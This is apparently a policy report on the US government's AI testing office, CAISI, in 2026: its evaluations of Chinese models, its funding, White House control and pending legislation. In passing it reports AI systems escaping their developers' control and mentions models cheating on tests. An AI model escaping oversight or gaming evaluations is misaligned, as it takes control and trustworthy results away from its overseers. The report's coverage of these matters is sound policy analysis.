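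Outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks, but developers cannot train their models on the questions. This mattered when CAISI evaluated a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished, it was closer to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

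To estimate the eight-month gap, CAISI combined the results of many benchmarks using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which each 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

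A single score does not show how a model's abilities vary by subject. V4 Pro did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics, 97% to 92%, but worse on hacking puzzles, where CAISI estimated its score at 32%, against 46% for Opus.

Hartford's charge of propaganda does not fit the later evaluations well, because some of their findings favor Chinese developers. The center found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and in July 2026 it found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd cites the V4 Pro evaluation.

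### Did the work change as much as the description?

Much of the center's technical work continued the institute's. Before Lutnick renamed it, the institute was already studying the security of AI agents, and its draft guidance covered deliberate misuse. Since then the office has published on cheating by models during tests, statistical methods for evaluations, and responses to incidents during training and testing, all of which would have fit the institute's old mission.

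CAISI also continued to work with American companies. For the GLM-5.2 report, it compared the Chinese model with versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the developers must have given CAISI special access.

Lutnick's list describes international work mainly as defending American interests, but the center still tests models jointly with its British counterpart. It also belongs to an international network that publishes advice on evaluation.

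The social side of the mission did shrink. When NIST revived the institute's consortium in May 2026, it dropped "safety" from that name too and set up six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. The National (2026) reported that NIST said the consortium would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption". According to FedScoop, the consortium had been quiet for so long that its activities since 2024 were unclear, so it is hard to know how much work the change displaced.

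Public reporting on the tests has also changed. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on named American models. Since the renaming, the center's detailed reports have mostly covered Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. It has not published most of its evaluations.

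## How did the White House take closer control of the center in 2026?

The White House took closer control of the center mainly through personnel decisions, a reported instruction to stop publishing and informal changes in who answers to whom. Trump also signed two executive orders that affected the center, one about testing models for hacking ability and one about vocabulary. Congress did not vote on any of these steps, though the Senate confirmed a new NIST director, who later became the center's acting head.

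| Date (2026) | What happened | Instrument | Part played by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns as director | Appointment by the Commerce Department | None |
| 2 June | Other agencies took the lead on classified tests of hacking ability | Executive order | None |
| June | CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing evaluations | Instruction known from press reports | None beforehand; a senator protested |
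| July | Fall resigned and NIST's director became acting head | Decision by the Commerce Department | The Senate had confirmed the NIST director in May |
| 29 September | AI companies signed a safety pact | Voluntary agreement | None |
| By 12 October | CAISI became CAISSI | Unclear, but it followed an executive order | None |
| October and November | Press reports described a shift of officials toward the White House | Planned transfer and informal request | None |

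### A director replaced within days

Accounts differ on how Burns lost the job in April. The Associated Press story on ABC News says the administration hired and then fired him. Mitchell reported on 23 April that the Commerce Department had picked Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

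The difference matters because it affects who made the decision. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had chosen to go in another direction. If the Post was right, the White House could already overrule the department's choice of director. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time.

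Fall had spent his career in government science and defense research. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then worked for nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Neither man needed Senate confirmation, because no statute creates the post of director.

At about the same time, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. Reuters reported the invitation only in October, relaying an article in The Information that cited a senior Commerce official. If the account is accurate, the White House gained control at least partly with Commerce's consent. But the official had a reason to make Commerce look cooperative, since the White House was by then complaining about coordination with the department.

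### Who tests what under the June order

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical version in late May after inviting top AI executives, Lennett wrote in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Politico had published a leaked draft on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

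The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes from the May draft in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the testing agencies must consult. Without that addition, the Commerce Department, which houses the center, would apparently have had no named role in the process.

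The order divides the work as follows:

- **Building the tests:** The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
- **Setting the threshold:** The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult several officials, including Kratsios, Cairncross and the head of CISA, but the order does not list Commerce among them.
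- **Arranging access:** The three agencies also design a voluntary framework for developers to submit their models.
- **Advising:** Commerce, through NIST's director, is one of several offices that the three agencies consult on the tests and the framework.

The order does not name CAISI. Another section directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for using AI to find and fix software flaws. The agencies that the Treasury must consult again include the NSA and CISA but not Commerce.

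Suppose a developer is training a model that can break into computer networks on its own. The developer can ask the government whether the model is likely to pass the NSA's threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. The developer can decline at any stage, and the order bars reading these provisions as authority to require a license.

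The same developer might also want a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The June process does not cover that, so the developer would still go to CAISI under a separate voluntary agreement. CAISI could also keep testing hacking ability, since the order preserves the powers agencies have by law. But a developer with little time before a launch might see no reason to let two government offices run similar tests.

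Under the order, the agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it is unclear who decides which ones to share. Senator Ted Budd took this to be the NSA director's decision, though the text more clearly gives the director the decision on the threshold.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Budd cited it when he wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The text of the instruction is not public, so its exact scope is uncertain.

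Budd (2026) addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, the two men Lutnick had reportedly asked to help run the center. Lutnick, who was formally in charge of it, only received a copy, as did the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the NSA's director. Budd evidently thought the decision was up to the White House.

His request was mild. He supported the administration's efforts to secure computer systems and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with the data used to train models. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and publish "to the extent possible", which would let the administration withhold anything it considered sensitive. The White House could also ignore the letter, since a letter from one senator has no legal force.

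After the halt began, CAISI still published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July and draft guidance on measuring uplift in November. Yet the Associated Press story of 8 November described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The White House may have allowed exceptions for Chinese models and general guidance. CAISI had published little about American models even before June, so outsiders cannot easily tell which reports the instruction stopped.

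According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, but Budd had raised the matter two months earlier. By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more support. A developer might want this because published government evaluations, unlike classified ones, can reassure its customers.

### Fall's resignation

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning, about three months after his appointment. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of the center. According to Axios, a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, but the department did not say so in April, when it announced Fall as the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership.

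The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The post was still vacant on 8 November, and no successor seems to have been announced by early December.

Of the center's three heads in 2026, only Raman held a post to which the Senate had confirmed him. It confirmed him on 18 May as Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, a position that includes running NIST, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). Senators were voting on a former engineering dean to lead all of NIST, two months before he also became the center's acting director. Because he is also responsible for NIST's many other laboratories and programs, Raman can give the center only part of his time.

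### The company pact and the new name

On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Trump announced a safety pact with leading AI companies and signed the order on "super intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the two documents were separate. Stanciuc lists signatures from leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

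The pact followed reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He praised the pact as "morally binding", according to a Deadline report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Vance presented it as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

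CAISI would have been an obvious choice to check whether the companies kept their promises, since it already had testing agreements with most of the developers involved. But as of 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Trump had instead asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks.

The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), covers agencies' letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump had already tried out the term "super intelligence" at the United Nations and in an online poll, where it beat "superior intelligence" with about 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of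 AI. Congress would have to pass a law to make that change.

NIST complied quickly. It last edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September. Other agencies took longer. NASA was still updating its communications in November, according to its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since revised). Some agencies were still using "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

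The order only partly explains the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation, but the new name also puts innovation ahead of standards. It is not clear who chose the name or which document made it official. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one did not come with a new list of tasks.

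### Moving officials to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's job is to coordinate federal work on AI, which gave the White House another way to direct the center.

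Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The article, which Reuters summarized, did not name the three officials. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

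The November story on ABC News describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The two articles may describe the same change, first as a plan and then in practice, but neither confirms that the three officials had moved. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

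Informal reporting lines are hard for outsiders to trace. The center still formally answers to the Secretary of Commerce, so a White House official who wants to delay a report or add a test has to persuade Commerce to agree, but doesn't have to leave a public record of doing so.

The arrangement may already have changed. On 23 November, DiMolfetta reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026) that Clayton would temporarily run the national cyber director's office, which Cairncross had headed. If the center's officials still report to that office, they now answer to Clayton, who also leads the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force. Trump's choice for the permanent job, Kirsten Davies, needs Senate confirmation.

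### Would closer ties help the center or compromise it?

Supporters of the change think working near the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's findings apparently counted for little when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which suggests that its isolation was a problem. Officials who report to the White House might at least hear about such decisions in time to contribute.

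Critics worry that political appointees could change the center's findings, or withhold them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Officials could also choose which models the center tests, drop a subject that embarrasses an ally or delay a report until after a product launch.

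The evidence for political influence is stronger than the evidence for the promised benefits. The administration reportedly removed one director because of his former employer and restricted what the center could publish. By early November the center still had no permanent leader and a budget of only $10 million. None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding, and no public account describes a case of it. But the halt to publication makes such interference harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare the center's results with those of other testers.

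It is less clear how much influence industry has over the center. The September pact suits companies because it relies on them to police themselves, but OpenAI wanted a stronger center, and the White House objected to Burns because of its dispute with Anthropic. A better test of the center's independence would be whether it can publish an unfavorable evaluation of a major American model.

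## How has the office been funded, and how much would the bills authorize?

Since fiscal 2024, Congress has allowed the office up to $10 million a year from NIST's general research budget. The House proposals of 2026 would authorize two to ten times as much, though an authorization does not itself provide money. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but in early December 2026 the office was still running on the previous year's funding.

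### The record year by year

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Provided | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, by four senators | Up to $10 million | "Up to" language in a statement accompanying the act |
| 2025 | $50 million, by the Biden administration | Up to $10 million | Continuing resolution for the full year |
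| 2026 | A cut of $325 million to NIST as a whole, by the Trump administration | Up to $10 million | "Up to" language in a statement accompanying the act |
| 2027 | $27 million, by the Trump administration | The 2026 level until 11 December | Short continuing resolution |

Senators made the first funding request, for $10 million, because the institute did not exist when Biden sent Congress his fiscal 2024 budget. They expected NIST to spend the money on staff, test environments and research partnerships, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* called the resulting funding a "down payment".

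NIST got no extra money for that payment. Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024), presented to the agency's advisers, said that Congress had just cut NIST's research programs from $890 million to $857 million and that the institute's share had to come out of what remained. NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) warned that if such cuts continued, NIST would have to choose between funding its research and keeping employees safe in failing buildings.

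For fiscal 2025, Biden requested $50 million for the institute, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *FY 25 Budget Requests Released*. Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, cites $47.7 million in additional funding for NIST's AI work, which is probably mostly the same money. Congress never passed a regular spending bill for NIST that year. In March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution, a law that keeps agencies running at roughly their earlier funding. The resolution extended the 2024 arrangement through September, so the institute got at most a fifth of what Biden requested.

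The Trump administration's first budget would have cut NIST by $325 million, MeriTalk reported. Congress rejected the cut and gave the agency $1.847 billion for fiscal 2026. That total looks like a large increase because it includes $663 million for outside projects that members of Congress had chosen. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

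### Fiscal 2027

The administration's next request would have cut NIST by more than half, to $853.9 million, mostly by dropping the outside projects and ending a program for small manufacturers. AI was the only area where NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asked for an increase. It wanted $16 million more for CAISI, on top of an existing $11 million, while quantum research would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. (NIST's June slides give CAISI's new total as $28 million, apparently because they add an inflation adjustment for all of the agency's AI work.)

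The House Appropriations Committee offered less. It allowed CAISI "up to" $15 million in the report on its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). Part of that would go to a new grant program for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The committee did not specify that share, so it is unclear how much of the extra $5 million would be left for testing models.

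In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, urged the House committee to raise funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a figure. None of the largest AI developers signed this request, although most of them had signed the October 2024 letter supporting the institute. By August, however, OpenAI had asked policymakers for more money for the center, ABC News reported.

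On 2 September, Congress passed a continuing resolution that funds agencies at fiscal 2026 levels through 11 December, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Is a Continuing Resolution*. The two chambers still had not finished the yearly spending bills at the end of November, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March.

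A stopgap funding bill restricts the center more than it does most offices. Continuing resolutions usually bar agencies from starting new activities, so NIST can hardly begin the expansion it requested, and the center could spend half of fiscal 2027 under the same funding ceiling it has had since 2024.

### How money reaches an office that no law authorizes

The office is funded from NIST's main research account. The fiscal 2026 appropriations act gives that account a lump sum of $1.249 billion, which NIST may spend on anything its general powers cover.

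Congress divides up the lump sum in an explanatory statement, which committee leaders publish alongside the act. For fiscal 2026 the statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, reserved "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for work through CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI $4 million and still comply, provided it spent at least $51 million on other AI research.

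The statement also adopted the two committees' directions on evaluating American and foreign models. So appropriators have already given NIST instructions on this kind of testing, though the committees that write authorizations have not managed to pass a bill.

Such instructions are weaker than a statute. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a program for disabled children that it had funded from a lump-sum appropriation. Committee reports had mentioned the program, but the Court held that such guidance does not legally bind an agency.

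Agencies mostly follow it anyway, because they need the same committees' help the next year. The House committee said the arrangement was "based on comity" and warned that it could write the details into law if agencies ignored its wishes. Its fiscal 2027 report would require agencies to notify the appropriations subcommittees 30 days before shifting funds in a way that relocates, reorganizes or renames an office. Congress would get advance warning of changes like those of 2025 and 2026, but would not get to vote on them.

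### What $10 million buys

NIST's request for fiscal 2027 shows what the work costs. The extra $16 million would pay for 34 new positions, among them AI researchers, evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. All but three would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, well below what leading AI companies offer. Since hiring takes time, NIST budgeted for only three quarters of the salaries in the first year. The money would go to:

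- pay and benefits: $5.1 million
- research contracts: $3.0 million
- other services from outside the government: $2.1 million
- communications, utilities and similar charges: $1.9 million
- equipment: $1.8 million
- everything else, including grants, travel and supplies: $2.1 million

That comes to about $470,000 per position. At the same rate, $10 million would support about 21 people along with their equipment and contracts. This is a rough estimate, because a new team has to buy things an established one already owns.

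The request has no separate line for computing, which could fall under several of these headings. A developer that runs its own model for the testers bears much of the computing cost. To test a Chinese model with downloadable weights, the center has to own or rent the computers itself. Long tests of AI agents also use a lot of computing time.

In April 2026, NIST also gave Congress a target for the new money. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four or five without it. The number of reports was the only measure of success NIST offered for the money, but about two months later CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing.

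The British institute receives about eight times as much as the American one, according to the Associated Press, or about $80 million a year. Even the administration's $27 million would be about a third of that. The current gap may help explain why developers have credited British testers, but not CAISI, with finding flaws in several 2026 models. However, the British institute also gives grants to outside researchers, so its advantage in testing is probably smaller than its advantage in funding.

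### What the bills would authorize

| Proposal | Per year | Fiscal years | Total | Share of the British budget, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill of 2024 | $10 million | 2025 | $10 million | One eighth |
| Senate bill of 2024 | No amount for the institute | – | – | – |
| House Science Committee bill, 2026 | $20 million | 2027–2032 | $120 million | A quarter |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to that bill | $100 million | 2027–2032, if the dates stayed the same | $600 million | One and a quarter |
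| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | $100 million | 2027–2029 | $300 million | One and a quarter |

At a House Science subcommittee hearing on 14 January 2026, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration's request in April was consistent with Kratsios's statement but was barely a quarter of Obernolte's figure.

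In early June, Obernolte and Trahan's draft of the Great American AI Act proposed $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The narrower bill that Obernolte took to the House Science Committee later that month would authorize only $20 million a year, less than the administration had requested for the first year.

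At the markup on 25 June, Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call reported that he then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. Babin, the committee's chair, also favored a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", presumably because he feared that a large sum would lose it Republican votes. He promised to work on the number with the sponsors before the bill reached the floor.

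Obernolte was right to be unsure. At the cost per position in NIST's request, $100 million would support more than 200 people, while all of NIST's AI programs together had 93 positions in fiscal 2026. The center could not hire that many people quickly, and the committee's bill would also limit how many technical experts it could hire under a special authority. Obernolte proposed removing that limit too, then withdrew the amendment. $100 million makes more sense if much of it goes to computing and outside contracts, or if Congress gives the center the additional duties in the Great American AI Act draft.

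The case against authorizing $20 million is easier to make, because opponents could use a low figure to argue against a larger appropriation. Appropriators can exceed an authorization, but House rules allow members to object when they do, unless the House waives the rule. A bill with no figure, like the Senate bill of 2024, would avoid that problem but leave the center's supporters with no target to cite.

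### Why an authorized sum may never arrive

The committees that write authorizations leave it to appropriators to find the money. Appropriators have to fund NIST in the same bill as the FBI, federal prisons and NASA, under one overall limit. Any extra money for the center therefore has to come from something else in that bill, often another part of NIST.

Congress authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025 under the 2020 law on AI, but the agency's budget tables show an appropriation of only $51 million. NIST committed $38.2 million that year, leaving much of the rest for fiscal 2026. If appropriators provided the same share of the $20 million that the House Science Committee's bill would authorize, the amount would be about $11 million, which is what NIST says CAISI already has.

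A statute does not guarantee that the president will request money for a program. The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advises small manufacturers, has had a basis in law since 1988. The administration requested nothing for it in fiscal 2027 while asking to more than double the budget of CAISI, which has no such basis, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). But House appropriators kept the partnership's funding at $175 million, citing its support in both parties and both chambers.

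## What would the bills of 2026 establish?

Four proposals from 2026 would establish the center in law. The furthest along is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 on 25 June. It would give the center a legal basis within NIST for five years, require it to evaluate AI systems for dangers to national security, and entitle its director to take part in White House discussions of AI policy. Developers could still refuse testing, and the director could choose not to publish the results. The other three proposals differ mainly in how much the center would have to do, who would run it and when its legal basis would expire.

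### The version the committee approved

Obernolte introduced the act as H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026. The House lists four cosponsors: Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Babin, the committee's chair. A week later the committee replaced the entire text with a substitute from Obernolte.

The substitute made some substantial changes, although the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* describes it as making "conforming and technical changes". The U.S. House of Representatives' draft of 16 June required the center to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, and to consult AI developers first. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) dropped both requirements, so the center would only support NIST's laboratories in developing standards. The substitute also gave the White House science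 office and the Director of National Intelligence a role in deciding which AI systems the bill covers. It made one duty more realistic by requiring the center to support activities toward American leadership in AI research, rather than to "ensure" that leadership.

The committee then adopted three Democratic amendments by voice vote. Bill Foster's amendment (House Science Committee, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026) adds AI agents to the subjects on which the center would help develop testing standards. Foushee's amendment, which the committee published under the same title, adds work on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs.

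The third, from George Whitesides of California, adds "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" to the risks that the center could test for under voluntary agreements, according to the House Science Committee. The term refers to AI systems doing AI research without people, which could speed up the development of their successors. But the center would test for this only "as considered practicable and appropriate", so a director could decide not to.

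Members withdrew four other amendments, including Obernolte's proposals for more money and more experts. The committee's record describes one of Foushee's as adding child safety assessments, but the amendment's text, from the House Science Committee, would also have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the bill's list of threats. Misalignment usually means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Without those two items, the list mostly covers what attackers do to models rather than what models might do by themselves. The word "safety" does not appear in the approved text.

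### A new center or the existing one?

The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to "establish" a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. It would have the same initials as the current CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The bill does not mention the existing office. Laws that replace one office with another often include a clause transferring the old office's staff, contracts and records, but this bill has none. The Secretary would most likely declare the existing office to be the new center. NIST could assign the office's employees to the center without any new power, because they already work for NIST. But a Secretary who disliked the current staff could instead take "establish" literally and start again with new people.

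A testing agreement with NIST as a whole would continue, while one that names only the old center might need an amendment. The bill's confidentiality rules cover information that companies provide so that the center can carry out its duties under the bill. They probably would not cover a model or document that a developer handed over before the bill became law, so a cautious developer would want a new agreement. The sponsors could avoid most of these problems with a short clause that turns the existing office into the new center and carries over its agreements.

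The bill also contains smaller mistakes. It assigns work to the "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", but the official who runs NIST is the Under Secretary for Standards and Technology. The bill's entry for the table of contents still calls the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These mistakes probably won't matter in court, but they suggest hasty drafting.

The bill allows, but does not require, the Secretary to study whether to move the center from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it an agency in its own right. If the Secretary does the study, Congress must receive it within 30 days.

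### The director and the White House

The Secretary, acting through NIST's head, would have three months to appoint a director. The director must have suitable experience, but the bill sets no specific qualifications. It also does not set a fixed term, require Senate confirmation or protect the director from dismissal. The Commerce Department could still replace a director within days, as it did in April 2026.

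The director would gain a stronger position in policymaking. Under the bill, the president's executive office would have to include the director in any discussion of AI policy it convenes among agencies. The director could also send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and to the White House science office. The word "directly" suggests that the Secretary of Commerce would not have to approve them first, but the Secretary can fire the director, so most directors would probably want to tell the Secretary beforehand.

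This right might not cover the classified testing process that Trump ordered in June 2026, because other agencies run it. It also would not cover a decision that the Commerce Department made alone, such as an export restriction on a particular model, unless the White House brought other agencies into the discussion.

The center would have to consult the White House science office, the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, but it would not have to follow their advice. It would also have to "seek to consult" private organizations, including small businesses, universities and nonprofits, but the director would choose which ones.

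### What the center would have to test

The 2024 House bill made most of the center's work optional. H.R. 9363 uses "shall" for a list of duties, of which these are the most important:

- **Security:** evaluate and improve defenses against seven threats, including jailbreaks, leaks of data, tampering with a model, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers
- **Voluntary agreements:** create a process for testing models with the cooperation of developers and outside evaluators
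- **Evaluations:** assess AI systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea
- **Standards:** help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, then find out whether companies use them and what stops those that do not
- **Trends:** compare the progress of American and adversary AI systems toward milestones that the director chooses

Tests under the voluntary agreements could be classified or unclassified. They would look for risks to national or economic security, especially those involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI has mainly been responsible for unclassified tests, so adding classified ones would widen its role and could duplicate the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered. The bill contains no rule for dividing the work.

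The bill does not require the center to test any particular model, test models before release, or run a minimum number of tests. A director who evaluated one American and one Chinese model a year could plausibly claim to have met the duty.

Companies "located in" a foreign adversary could not sign testing agreements, though the center could still test their public models. Because the restriction depends on a company's location rather than who controls it, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might qualify. The center would not have to sign an agreement with the subsidiary, since the agreements are voluntary for both sides.

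### A definition left to the center

Much of the bill applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence system", a term the center would define. NIST's head, acting through the center's director, would have 180 days to publish a definition based on the features and capabilities of AI systems that matter for national or economic security. NIST's head would have to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency, and could update the definition later.

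The June draft used the term "covered frontier system". Dropping "frontier" makes it easier to include a small, specialized model, such as one trained only on genetic data that could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Leaving the definition to the center is useful because AI changes faster than Congress can amend a statute. A fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, can soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. But leaving it to the center could also let the executive branch define the term so narrowly that the center had little to do. The government could also end up with two official thresholds, because Trump's June order lets the NSA's director decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" for the classified tests.

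The delay also makes it unclear which companies' information the bill protects. The protection covers information supplied by a "covered entity", which the bill defines as an organization with a "demonstrated ability" to develop or evaluate a covered system. No system is officially covered until the center publishes its definition. Even then, a startup building its first advanced model might not qualify, because it has not yet demonstrated that ability.

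### Publication and confidentiality

The director "may" publish the center's evaluations. NIST can already publish such work under its general powers, so the clause adds little beyond naming the director as the person who decides. The clause refers only to the paragraph on evaluations, not to the one on voluntary agreements. A test of an American model under one of those agreements probably falls under both paragraphs, but a company could argue otherwise.

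The substitute added a requirement that the center's publications follow the internal review procedures of NIST's laboratories, as far as the director considers "practicable and appropriate". Review by other scientists could catch errors and make the reports more credible, but it could also delay them, and a new model may replace the tested one within months.

The Secretary would have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, on how American and adversary systems compare, and on new AI capabilities that could threaten security. The bill does not require anyone to make the report public. The deadline for the first report has already passed, because it depends on when the president submitted the fiscal 2027 budget.

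The confidentiality rules would protect everything a covered entity shares for the center's work, whether or not the company marks it as secret. The center could not release such information under public records law or publish it without the company's consent. Federal, state, local and tribal governments could not use it to regulate the company's related activities.

If a developer gives the center an unreleased model and a document explaining how it was trained, the document is clearly protected. The model's score on a hacking test is a harder case, because the center produced the score but needed the developer's model to do so. The developer can keep the score secret if it counts as information from the developer; otherwise, the director can publish it. The bill should settle this, since the public value of the tests depends on it.

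Another clause lets the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those of foreign adversaries. The ban on using information for regulation applies only to governments within the United States. If the center passed a company's information to a foreign institute, only an agreement between the two could stop that country's regulators from using it.

### Fifteen experts and five years

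The Secretary could hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president's salary. This would help the center compete with AI companies for staff, though the companies could still pay far more.

The limit applies to appointments under "this subsection", which also gives the Secretary power to appoint the center's ordinary staff. Read literally, the bill would allow only 15 appointments in total, counting both experts and ordinary staff. The sponsors presumably meant to limit only the specially paid experts, and NIST could use its general powers to hire the other staff. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment, in the version from the House Science Committee, would have solved the problem by deleting the limit. He conceded at the markup that the right number was not yet clear, Roll Call reported.

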